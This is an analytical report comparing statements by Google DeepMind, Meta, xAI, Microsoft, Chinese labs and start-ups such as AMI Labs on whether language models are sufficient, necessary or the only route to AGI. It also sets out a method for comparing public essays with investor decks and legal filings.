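In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who runs Google's tools for developers, argues that within roughly 12 months models will absorb the harnesses that start-ups are now building. If he is right, claims about a model in a harness will soon apply to the model itself. But he expects "jagged" superintelligence in fields such as mathematics and finance well before AGI, so he doesn't treat excellence at a few subjects as evidence that AGI is close.

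### The 2025 safety paper

In April 2025, 30 researchers published Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan begins with five assumptions. The first is that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. A critic who read no further could report that Google DeepMind officially assumes language models will lead to AGI.

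The definition that follows rules this out. Shah and colleagues say the current paradigm rests on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. They give large language models and AlphaGo as examples, and they count tools and agents as part of the paradigm. They exclude systems that hardly learn and human minds uploaded to a computer. LeCun's world models, which are trained on video, would easily meet this definition.

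They defend the assumption against two objections. One is that progress will stall. They reply that more computation, more data and better algorithms have driven past progress, that all three trends could plausibly continue at their historical rates until about 2030, and that AI should keep improving as a result.

The other objection is that a new paradigm will take over. Their answer has three parts:

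- The present paradigm has a head start in money and trained staff.
- While it keeps delivering, companies have less reason to fund alternatives, which are riskier, take longer and could leave existing data centres stranded.
- No mature alternative looks nearly as promising.

Only the last of these concerns the merits of the alternatives, and Shah and colleagues call it "not decisive". The first two would hold even if a neglected method worked well. They can therefore lead an industry to dig LeCun's single trench even if nobody believes the other approaches would fail. Shah and colleagues also say that the rising cost of frontier models makes cheaper methods more attractive, which favors exploring alternatives.

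The assumption is also partly practical. Nobody can write a safety plan for a kind of AI that nobody can describe, and the plan has to be ready if AGI does come from the present paradigm. Planning for the most likely route to AGI doesn't imply that it is the only one.

Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues raise a more specific doubt, writing that current architectures give up some capacity for step-by-step reasoning so that developers can train them in parallel. A model that could form new concepts while it works might therefore need significant architectural innovation. They cite ARC-AGI as a test of this kind of learning that is easy for people and hard for AI. Seventeen months later, OpenAI achieved a near-perfect score on a newer version with the help of an adapter, which weakens that part of their evidence.

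### The 2026 paper on superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct statement on sufficiency by researchers at any of the three labs. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large organisations of human experts on virtually all tasks. Shane Legg, Allan Dafoe and Samuel Albanie co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 one.

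They write that purely scaling up the pretraining of a Transformer "is not sufficient for ASI or AGI". They therefore deny sufficiency in both base-model columns. In their section on paradigms, they report a "relatively broad consensus" that the whole current recipe, including RL, run-time reasoning, document retrieval and tool use, also falls short of AGI. They cite no survey for this consensus, and Brockman, at least, doesn't seem to share it. They are more cautious in their summary, where they call it unclear whether today's paradigm is sufficient or can be extended.

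Their definition of AGI is also much less demanding than Hassabis's. It only requires matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas Shah and colleagues had used the 99th percentile of skilled adults on non-physical tasks. The difference is clearest in the Einstein test, Hassabis's question of whether an AI could have found general relativity with what Einstein knew. They quote it as a test for superintelligence, but Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that it was not one. Their denial is therefore more striking, because they say that existing techniques fall short even of an ordinary person's range.

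They think continual learning, working memory, much longer contexts and reliable decisions in interactive environments are still missing, a list similar to Hassabis's. But they class these as "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which they think may develop fairly smoothly into AGI, more by adding components than by replacing them. They reserve "paradigm shift" for larger changes, such as completely new architectures, pretraining by RL instead of prediction, or computer hardware that works more like neurons.

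They also explain what could force a larger change. The most serious problems would come from training on a fixed collection of human data. One is that a model that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may draw the wrong conclusions about cause and effect. Another is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that models can recombine human concepts but can't form basic new ones. For example, they think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to relativity.

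Nobody has run that experiment at scale, and finding enough text would be hard. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, among AI's results in 2026. Humans had posed that problem, so the proof doesn't refute Lerchner, but it makes the January verdict of "nowhere near" seem rather dated.

The paper's four pathways are easy to misread as four routes to AGI. They all start from AGI and lead to superintelligence:

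- scaling up computation, models and data
- new algorithms and paradigms
- large groups of AI agents working together
- AI that improves AI

The authors expect progress on several of these at once, and they give scaling a great deal of weight. Scaling is the only pathway with a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate. They estimate "effective compute", which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, by multiplying three yearly growth rates:

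1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to ten. If all that growth went into running copies of one system, a single copy would become a thousand in three years. They argue that a vast number of human-level AGIs running very fast would be hard to distinguish from superintelligence, even if no single copy ever got smarter. They are less optimistic about an individual system, and think its continued improvement needs, in practice, qualitative innovation as well as more computation.

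They disagree with Hassabis on necessity, or are at least less certain. They say it is unclear whether superintelligence will use neural networks at all, or whether large-scale pretraining will play an important role. They don't flatly contradict him, because he was talking about AGI and they were talking about what comes later. But his "of that, I'm sure" expresses his own view, not a settled position among the lab's researchers.

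| Statement | Sufficiency | Exclusivity | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Thought possible, but doubted on balance | Blank, though his remarks lean against it | Asserted, for foundation models |
| Vinyals, May 2026 | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Brin, June 2026 | Thought possible, for modified Transformers | Blank | Blank |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Blank, because their paradigm is much wider than language models | Blank | Blank |
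| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Denied for existing techniques; thought possible for an evolved version | Not asserted; other designs thought possible | Blank |

Hassabis also belongs in the research automation row, as "thought possible", because of his remark about self-improvement.

### What the lab builds

When Kantrowitz asked Hassabis about advertising in chatbots, Hassabis said that actions speak louder than words, and wondered why a company that expected AGI soon would bother with adverts. Google's statements can be tested the same way. If Google believes that language models probably need something more to reach AGI, it should be working on that.

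Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, is the best example of the lab's work beyond language models. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis works on it directly, which shows that he takes the gap in physical understanding seriously enough to spend his own time on it. He plans to merge the two kinds of model, so his work on Genie doesn't show that he sees it as a rival to Gemini.

Gemini Robotics is weaker evidence of a separate approach because it uses Gemini, a foundation model, to control robots. This fits Hassabis's claim that such a model will be the key component. It would also fit Brockman's view if robots turned out to need little beyond a good multimodal model.

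AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a specialised system can do something a general language model can't yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that more than three million researchers use it. AlphaFold also shows that Google works on more than language models. But it works in a single domain, and nobody proposes that a larger version would become AGI, so it provides little evidence about which methods lead to general intelligence.

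AlphaEvolve is more relevant. It puts a language model inside an evolutionary search. The model proposes programs, and the search keeps and varies the best ones. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he is very interested in hybrids like this, and that discovering new knowledge may take more than existing methods. AlphaEvolve supports the idea that a language model achieves more as part of a larger system. Whether it counts against language models depends on whether they are allowed a harness, since one could call the evolutionary search a harness.

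Gemini is still the centre of the lab's work. Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023 partly to pool the computing power for training it, and the Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users by the time Hassabis changed jobs. Vinyals said the project began with the idea that one strong model could replace the many separate ones in Google's products, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Kilpatrick describes a newer model, Omni, as a replacement for several separate systems. Google therefore does a wide range of research, but it has chosen to bet on Gemini, and the results of its other projects tend to end up in that family of models.

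### Google's interest in more breakthroughs

Google DeepMind pursues many lines of research, so it has an interest in saying that AGI needs many. If scaling were enough, a rival with a larger training run could get there first, whereas a need for new inventions would favor Google, which invented the Transformer. Hassabis made this argument to Kantrowitz, saying that Google's "deep and rich research bench" lets it pursue both scaling and new ideas with maximum force. When CNBC asked him about an AI bubble, he said his job was to make sure Google could win whatever happened. Google's search profits also let it fund long projects that Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to afford.

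This is a good reason to discount his estimate of one or two breakthroughs a little, just as we should discount Brockman's confidence in GPT because OpenAI sells GPT. But Google also sells Gemini and gains when customers believe that Gemini is on the way to AGI, so it has an interest in promoting both its research and its existing models. Some of what its people say also goes against the flattering story about research. Hassabis allows that foundation models might turn out to be the only component, and Brin, who has as much reason as anyone to praise Google's researchers, thinks a modified Transformer could be enough.

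## Testing the statements of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Chinese labs and newer rivals

Meta rebuilt its AI work around a new family of language models in 2025 and has since explained in some detail how it trains them. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, left saying that the people Meta had hired were too taken with language models. For Meta, unlike most labs, readers can therefore check a critic's account of what insiders believe against what the company has published.

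### Meta's three kinds of scaling

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, writes mainly about who should have superintelligence. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he promises personal agents, tutors and tools for invention, none of which depends on a particular training method. Meta describes its training method in its technical posts.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It names three things that Meta scales on the way to "personal superintelligence": pretraining, RL and the reasoning a model does when it runs. Meta says that the model acquires its core understanding, reasoning and coding abilities in pretraining, and that RL then amplifies them. It also says that changes to architecture, optimisation and data let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training compute, which suggests that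 Meta does not rely on size alone.

"Amplify" puts Meta fairly close to Jakub Pachocki's view that RL draws out what the base model already has. Meta's evidence fits that view but can't confirm it. During RL, the model got better at solving training problems on the first attempt and also at solving them at least once in 16 attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

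1 − (1 − p)^16

Raising the chance of success on each independent attempt from 1% to 10% lifts the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from about 15% to about 81%. A large gain over 16 attempts can therefore come from making a rare success more common, without any new ability.

In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plotted each model's score on the kinds of task Meta had targeted after pretraining against its score on tasks Meta hadn't targeted. At the same score on targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on untargeted ones than the trend for the older Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta credits the larger, stronger base model, which it says makes the later training carry over better to unfamiliar work. This is decent support for Greg Brockman's similar claim about base models at OpenAI, although it compares only two models, which may differ in other ways.

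Meta clearly believes that pretraining and RL will take it a long way. Its goal is personal superintelligence, an agent that knows its user and acts for them, which isn't quite AGI. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta trains its models end to end for this, with a lot of visual data. The fair entry for sufficiency is "thought likely" for a model in a harness, with a note that the target is Meta's own.

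Some remarks by Meta's leaders reject reliance on a single model without casting doubt on language models. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said in July 2026 that the industry had "moved past the world where one model rules everything", in an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. He was explaining why a product should send easy tasks to cheap models and save the expensive one for hard tasks. In the same answer he said he really believed in scaling laws. TMCnet's *Alexandr Wang’s Transition from Data to “Superintelligence” at Meta* reports that Wang said no single AGI model will do everything, which is compatible with several language models working together.

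Zuckerberg came closer to describing a real limit in July 2025, when he told investors that a system meant to be smarter than people can't learn only from people and will need some way to improve itself. His statement counts against the idea that text prediction alone is enough. It is also why Meta is listed under research automation as "thought likely".

He wasn't certain the bet would succeed, either. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports his account of committing $100 billion or more before he had seen the new models, and of asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta's finance chief repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be very bad. They were worried about whether Meta could build a good model rather than whether good models lead to AGI, but the exchange shows that a company can stake this much on a method without being sure of it.

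### LeCun's account of the new hires

LeCun told the Financial Times over lunch that the people hired for the superintelligence push were "completely LLM-pilled", according to Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He used the phrase again at Davos in January 2026 to describe the whole industry. The Decoder explains it as being all in on the technology, which would make it a description of a bet. LeCun has since defined it as a belief, applying it at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026 to people who think that scaling language models leads to superintelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

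By his own definition, he accuses Meta's recruits of believing that language models are sufficient, not that they are the only thing that could work.

LeCun was well placed to hear what the new group thought, since he had been at Meta for 12 years and Wang had become his manager. But he had lost the argument over strategy, he was raising money for a competing approach, and he didn't name or quote any recruit who held the belief. He said only that "perhaps" Wang was among those who would like him to stop calling language models a dead end, which is little evidence of what Wang thinks of world models.

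LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg liked his research on world models. At VivaTech he added that Bosworth had backed it too, and that he was still on good terms with both men. This is the most useful part of his testimony because it doesn't help his case. He would be unlikely to have volunteered it if he wanted to show that Meta's leadership had closed its mind to other methods. It suggests that the two executives thought a rival method was worth funding while they put far more into language models.

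He attributes his departure mostly to priorities. In 2025 Zuckerberg created a new unit, TBD Lab, to connect Meta's research group with the team that built Llama, and the researchers got pulled into short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what they could publish. Meta wasn't interested in some of the likely uses of his work, such as jet engines and heavy industry.

Bosworth agrees with LeCun that Meta explored too little, but they disagree about what it should have explored. LeCun complained that the Llama team had ignored new ideas in favour of things that were "essentially safe and proved". Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta had used up all its future bets on Llama 3, so that by Llama 4 nobody was exploring new directions and the company had fallen behind. But the examples he gave of what Meta had missed, reasoning and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of a large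 model for each token), are both ways to build a better language model.

Fortune (2026) notes that many people saw Meta's second AI unit, which works on products and data, as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. The unit is a hedge against Wang's group being slow, but it doesn't protect Meta if language models are the wrong method.

### What Musk and Suleyman have said

In September 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his AI company, xAI, now had a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5, its planned next model, and that he had never thought so before. The next month he put the probability at 10% and rising, though few executives give a number. Grok is a language model that xAI trains with a great deal of RL, so his statement counts as "thought possible" for sufficiency. The headline "Musk thinks Grok could reach AGI" would be accurate, but it would omit that he thought there was a 90% chance Grok 5 wouldn't.

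He was talking about one model, so not all of the other 90% counts against the method. He presumably assigned some of it to later versions of Grok.

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has also worked on other kinds of model. Sacra's *xAI world models for gaming and robotics* relays a Financial Times report from October 2025 that the company was building world models and had hired researchers from Nvidia to do it. Sacra interprets this as an attempt to turn Grok into a simulator of how the world changes. The hiring is better evidence than the interpretation, and even the hiring proves only so much, because Musk also runs a company that makes cars and robots and could use a good world model whether or not it leads to AGI.

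Microsoft long relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. A new agreement in October 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. The following month, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running Microsoft AI, announced a team to work on what he called humanist superintelligence. In the launch essay, he treated reasoning models as a turning point on the way to superintelligence. He wanted systems with limited autonomy, aimed at particular problems such as medical diagnosis.

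Suleyman chose those limits for safety. He wasn't claiming that a more general system was impossible, and he didn't compare language models with other approaches. A superintelligent diagnostician might not count as AGI. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would be able to do most white-collar tasks at a computer within 12 to 18 months, another forecast that doesn't specify a method. His sufficiency cell stays blank, although the credit he gives to reasoning models suggests he leans towards thinking language models are sufficient.

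### Stages and bets in China

Among the Chinese labs, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has changed his position most clearly. He has given two long interviews to the Chinese business outlet Waves, both translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2023 he said that DeepSeek wanted to test the idea that human intelligence might essentially be language. He suggested that what people experience as thinking may really be weaving words together in their heads, and that if so, AGI could emerge from a large language model.

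This is about as direct a theory of why text might be enough as any lab founder has offered. He presented it as a conjecture, so it counts as "thought possible". It still belongs in the far left column, where critics usually look for such claims and rarely find one.

By July 2024 he was describing three bets: mathematics and code, multimodal learning, and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to Go because a computer can check the answers, so a system might reach high intelligence by teaching itself. He included multimodal learning because AGI might also require taking part in the real world. The earlier conjecture about language was now one bet among several, and he said DeepSeek remained open to every possibility. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are the only route to AGI. Both interviews came before R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous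 for RL in January 2025.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages of AI development at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. AI first learns from people, then acts for them using tools, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He said the industry was in the second stage. He said AI had advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and code because people had already put that knowledge into text, but that it would need raw data from the physical world to go further. He also expected models in the third stage to improve their own training and architecture.

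Wu therefore doubts that text is enough, and he predicts some form of research automation. The system he describes could still be a language model with many more sensors attached. He called large models the operating system of the future, which describes Alibaba's bet and also serves its commercial interest, since it sells cloud computing.

Two other labs, Moonshot and Zhipu, give their views in documents that accompany their models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, wrote in July 2025 that human data is finite and growing more slowly than computing power. It described pretraining as the foundation that makes RL practical, and said that language models would surpass human ability by learning from their own interactions. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, from the same summer, connects AGI with human-level cognition across many fields, and says that this requires problem-solving, generalisation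 and self-improvement. Neither company says that a different kind of system would fail. Moonshot comes closer to claiming that language models trained with RL would be enough, because it explains how they would get past the limits of human text. Zhipu lists abilities that AGI needs but doesn't say whether its present methods will produce them all.

Like the American labs, the Chinese labs build language models and explain what they plan to add. The most recent quotation about text prediction alone comes from Liang in 2023.

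### LeCun's case against predicting everything

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is pursuing what he thinks the rest of the industry is missing. It was seeking €500 million in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and by March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, equal to about three days of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

LeCun gives the technical argument most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*. He sees three limits in language models.

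The first is that they learn by predicting every detail. This is manageable with text, because the next token comes from a fixed list and a model can give each token a probability. A model can't list every possible next frame of a video. Even a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10^1,233 possible versions. A model can't work out most of the details that distinguish them, such as the exact movement of leaves, from the earlier frames.

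His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation into a shorter summary, and a predictor P guesses the next summary instead of the next frame. In a simple version that includes an action a, training tries to reduce

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the system sees now and y is what it sees afterwards. If the leaves can't be predicted, E can learn to leave them out. He compares this with the gas laws, which relate pressure to temperature and ignore the position of every molecule. The danger is that E may leave everything out. An encoder that returned the same summary for every frame would make the error zero and learn nothing, so much of the difficulty in building a JEPA lies in preventing this collapse.

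The number of possible frames doesn't settle the argument by itself. There are far more possible pages of text than tiny black-and-white frames, and language models handle this by choosing one token at a time. Developers can do the same with video by cutting it into small patches. LeCun replies that this doesn't work very well because the input doesn't contain the missing details. His case therefore depends on how well such models work, and Google DeepMind is betting that its video models can lead to something better.

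The second limit is planning. A system with a world model can try out many sequences of actions and pick one that leads to its goal, even in a new situation. LeCun says a "pure LLM" doesn't search this way. He grants that some systems do, by generating many candidate answers and having another network choose the best, but says they are no longer pure language models.

That concession moves much of his objection to the left-hand columns of the grid. It also means that he and Brockman could disagree about whether the same reasoning system is a language model.

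The third limit is the work of correcting a model's mistakes one type of question at a time. Experts can write good answers to common questions, but there are endless rare ones, so a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid. This objection is strongest against training on experts' answers and weaker against RL on programs and proofs, which, as he says, software can run and check. Meta's plot of unfamiliar tasks is also some evidence against the objection, since the stronger base model did better on tasks nobody had targeted.

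LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence that people and animals both have, which includes understanding the physical world. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that current systems are "completely helpless" in that area. A model that did every office job but couldn't control a robot would therefore not refute him. Brockman's claim is different, because a robot's failure at a physical task, such as dropping a cup, would not refute it.

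### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, left to found Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $3 billion. He divides recent AI history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

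Sutskever explained why in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said models do very well on tests but make odd mistakes in ordinary work, such as adding a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career, because that student has something the training didn't supply. Sutskever thinks models generalise much worse than people, and that finding out why is the central problem.

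Within days of using the phrase "age of research", Ilya Sutskever clarified on X that scaling today's methods will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing. Critics sometimes quote the phrase as though he had said that scaling is over. He denies that existing methods are sufficient, but he hasn't said whether the missing part would replace the language model or train it better. An improved learning rule applied to a Transformer would be consistent with everything he said.

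He has also kept his company's approach largely private. LeCun joked to the Financial Times that investors in Safe Superintelligence "have no idea what they do".

### World models and learning by trial and error

Transformer distinguishes world models from RL, two approaches that people often group together. A world model is something a system has and RL is something it does, so a company can back either without the other, though LeCun eventually wants both.

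World models have produced early results. A robot using V-JEPA 2, which Meta released while LeCun was still there, followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. But so far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised about $1 billion to build models of three-dimensional space. Li argues that language models know a lot about the world but have no grounding in it, and that spatial intelligence is the next thing AI needs. General Intuition, which raised $133.7 million in its first round, trains on clips of video games together with a record of what the player did. De Witte, in *World Models*, an essay that he wrote with the newsletter Not Boring, uses two formulas to explain why those records matter. An ordinary video model learns

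P(x_{t+1} | x_t)

the probability of the next frame given the current one. A world model learns

P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

the probability of the next state given the current state and an action. With only the first, a system can say what usually happens next. The second lets it ask what would happen if it turned left.

De Witte, who runs General Intuition, claims that world models offer a path to general intelligence "that language and code alone cannot". The word "alone" makes the claim much easier to defend. OpenAI and Google also train on images and sound. Demis Hassabis expects to merge world models into Gemini, so he could agree with De Witte without changing his plans.

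The best-known bet on RL comes from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and later left to start Ineffable Intelligence. News reports in February 2026 said he was seeking about $1 billion. In a 2025 essay on what they called the era of experience, Silver and Rich Sutton argued that human data can teach a system what people know, but that to go further it has to learn from the results of its own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the world instead of from a person's opinion. Moonshot cited the same essay in support of training language models with RL. The argument can therefore support either leaving language models behind or continuing to train them, depending on whether starting from human text helps or gets in the way.

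People who favour these alternatives often point out that humans learn from very little experience. Transformer gives the example of a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 50 hours. Waymo's cars learn from real and simulated driving, but they have needed more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, so learning from experience hasn't removed the need for a lot of it. Transformer also grants that language models may reach something people call AGI before any of the alternatives is ready.

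### Whether the challengers claim the only route

LeCun said at VivaTech that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. No executive quoted so far from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has dismissed a rival method so completely.

Still, to claim exclusivity for his own approach, he would have to reject all the other alternatives as well.

LeCun's objection to predicting every detail applies to video generators as much as to text models, so he also rejects world models that draw realistic frames. He has said that predictions have to happen in an abstract representation, not at the level of pixels. Read strictly, this means that any system that reaches human-level intelligence will contain something that works like JEPA. If he also held that such a system would be enough with nothing fundamentally different added, he would be claiming that JEPA is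 both necessary and sufficient, which is what critics say the labs claim about language models.

LeCun told the Financial Times that his approach was a path towards superintelligence, but that there might be an obstacle nobody had seen yet. Sutskever and De Witte claim less. Sutskever says only that current methods leave something out, and De Witte says only that language and code alone do.

All of these founders need investors to believe that language models will fall short, and a start-up with a billion dollars has little hope of beating Meta or OpenAI at building them. This is a reason to discount their confidence about as much as Brockman's. They don't need investors to believe that every other alternative will fail too, and they mostly don't claim it.

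| Lab | Strongest statement | Speaker | Date | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Pretraining, RL and run-time reasoning are scaling towards personal superintelligence | Company post | April 2026 | Sufficiency: thought likely for Meta's own target, for a model in a harness |
| xAI | Grok 5 has a 10% chance of reaching AGI | Elon Musk | October 2025 | Sufficiency: thought possible, for a model in a harness |
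| Microsoft | Reasoning models were a turning point on the way to superintelligence | Mustafa Suleyman | November 2025 | Sufficiency: blank |
| DeepSeek | AGI could emerge from a large language model | Liang Wenfeng | 2023 | Sufficiency: thought possible, for a text-only base model |
| DeepSeek | Bets on mathematics and code, multimodal learning and language; open to every possibility | Liang Wenfeng | July 2024 | Chosen bet: asserted. Exclusivity: not asserted; other methods thought possible |
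| Alibaba | AI will improve itself until it surpasses people | Eddie Wu | September 2025 | Research automation: asserted |
| Moonshot | Learning from their own interactions will let language models surpass human ability | Company post | July 2025 | Sufficiency: thought likely, for a model after RL, if surpassing human ability counts as AGI |
| Zhipu | Human-level cognition takes problem-solving, generalisation and self-improvement together | Company report | Summer 2025 | Sufficiency: blank |
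| AMI Labs | Language models offer no path to human-level intelligence | Yann LeCun | June 2026 | Sufficiency: denied. Exclusivity for JEPA: not asserted |
| Safe Superintelligence | Scaling will keep helping, but something important will be missing | Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Sufficiency: denied for existing techniques |
| World Labs | Language models have knowledge without grounding | Fei-Fei Li | November 2025 | Sufficiency: doubted |
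| General Intuition | World models offer a path that language and code alone cannot | Pim De Witte | March 2026 | Sufficiency: denied, for models of language and code alone |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Going beyond human knowledge takes learning from experience | David Silver, with Rich Sutton | April 2025, before the company existed | Sufficiency: denied, for base models |

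## Comparing public essays with internal plans and legal filings

Most of the statements so far were made in public, in essays, interviews and company posts. A critic can fairly object that no lab would publicly announce that it had written off every rival method, and that its real opinion is more likely to appear in what it tells investors, staff or colleagues. Leaks, lawsuits and disclosure requirements have made some documents of that kind public.

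### How the documents lean

| Document | Main readers | What the author wants | Cost of an error | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | The public, recruits, politicians | Influence and reputation | Embarrassment | Large themes, hedged forecasts, little on method |
| Interview | The public | Attention | Embarrassment, softened by blaming loose phrasing | Short, bold answers shaped by the question |
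| Investor deck | A few professional investors | Money | A fraud claim, if investors can prove deception | Ambition, and plans that look firmer than they are |
| Staff memo | Employees, and whoever they forward it to | Effort and morale | Loss of trust | Urgency and a single priority |
| Court exhibit | Colleagues at first, then a judge | Whatever the email was for; later, a win in court | Penalties for tampering or hiding evidence | Candid text, slanted selection |
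| Share prospectus | Share buyers and their lawyers | Money, and protection from lawsuits | Liability for false or missing facts | Many warnings, little technical detail |
| Regulator's form | Officials | Permission to keep selling | Fines | Narrow answers to the questions asked |

Companies use both pitch decks and prospectuses to sell shares, but decks tend to be optimistic and prospectuses cautious. In the United States, an investor who sues over a private pitch generally has to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. An investor who sues the company over a public offering only has to show that the registration papers misstated or left out a fact that mattered. Courts are more forgiving of a forecast that has specific warnings beside it, so lawyers add warnings freely. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's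 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long risk lists are common in filings of this kind.

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company expects what it warns about. A flat statement of present fact is much stronger evidence, because getting it wrong would be expensive for the company.

Bias in court exhibits comes from the lawyers, who have outside readers in mind when they choose which emails to file. The people who wrote the emails usually didn't. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about whether the company had betrayed its non-profit mission, so neither side had much reason to choose emails for what they reveal about training methods. This makes the technical remarks in them more trustworthy than the remarks about money and control.

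Executives know that staff memos leak, and some become public almost at once, such as the one in which Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced Hassabis's new job.

### How to compare a public text with a private one

A public essay and the internal plan or legal filing compared with it should come from the same lab and from within a few months of each other. With a longer gap, a change of mind can look like dishonesty. For example, Sam Altman doubted in 2023 that language models would be enough for AGI but sounded confident in 2025. A reader who compared a public remark from one year with a private remark from the other could wrongly conclude that he said one thing in public and another in private.

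The next step is to find wording as close as possible to the original and separate it from the reporter's summary. The researcher then enters each text in the grid of claims on its own, before comparing them, because someone who has just read an exciting leak tends to find hints of it in the essay. When the two texts differ, the researcher checks whether the difference concerns method, since many differences concern money or speed instead.

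If a lab wrote in public that other designs might work, but told its investors or staff in the same months that they won't, that would support the charge that it sees language models as the only route to AGI. A private text that only makes bolder claims than the public one, or focuses more on profit, wouldn't support the charge.

### "Core Views" and Claude-Next

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck for the company's Series C funding round, part of an effort to raise up to $5 billion over two years.

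In the essay, Anthropic named three main ingredients of progress: training data, computation and improved algorithms. Some of its staff had suspected since the mid-2010s that the total amount of computation used for training mattered most. Anthropic said the scaling laws showed how to make AI smarter predictably, "just by making them larger and training them on more data". It also listed five things that had looked like possible "walls" in 2019: multimodality, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer between tasks, and long-term memory. It gave the first two as examples of walls that had since fallen and left the status of long-term memory open. It thought rapid progress was more likely than not, but said that progress might slow or stop and that its whole picture might be wrong.

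Anthropic also said in the essay that its capabilities research included making language models more efficient and improving RL algorithms, and that it generally didn't publish such work because it didn't want to speed up the field. The existence of unpublished RL research was therefore public that March.

The deck was more concrete. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch's report that Anthropic planned a "frontier model", tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Anthropic expected to have to spend a billion dollars over the next 18 months. TechCrunch also reported Anthropic's estimate that training would take around 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

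The phrase that attracted the most curiosity called Claude-Next a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) repeated. TechCrunch explained that it referred to constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic had published in December 2022. Developers write a set of principles, and a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. "Self-teaching" was therefore a later training stage for a language model, in which AI feedback replaced some of the human ratings. It was not a secret alternative to language models, though the phrase sounds like one out of context. Anthropic had also mentioned the technique in its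 March essay, as a way to depend less on human feedback.

| Claim | Essay, March 2023 | Deck, reported April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Thought possible, for a model in a harness | Blank |
| Exclusivity | Blank | Blank |
| Necessity | Blank | Blank |
| Chosen bet | Asserted | Asserted |
| Research automation | Thought possible | Blank |

In its public essay, Anthropic worried about competitive races and said it might prefer slower progress. In the deck, according to TechCrunch, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This is a serious discrepancy when judging how sincerely Anthropic wanted a slower race. But both documents describe methods that rely heavily on more computation and add training on AI feedback.

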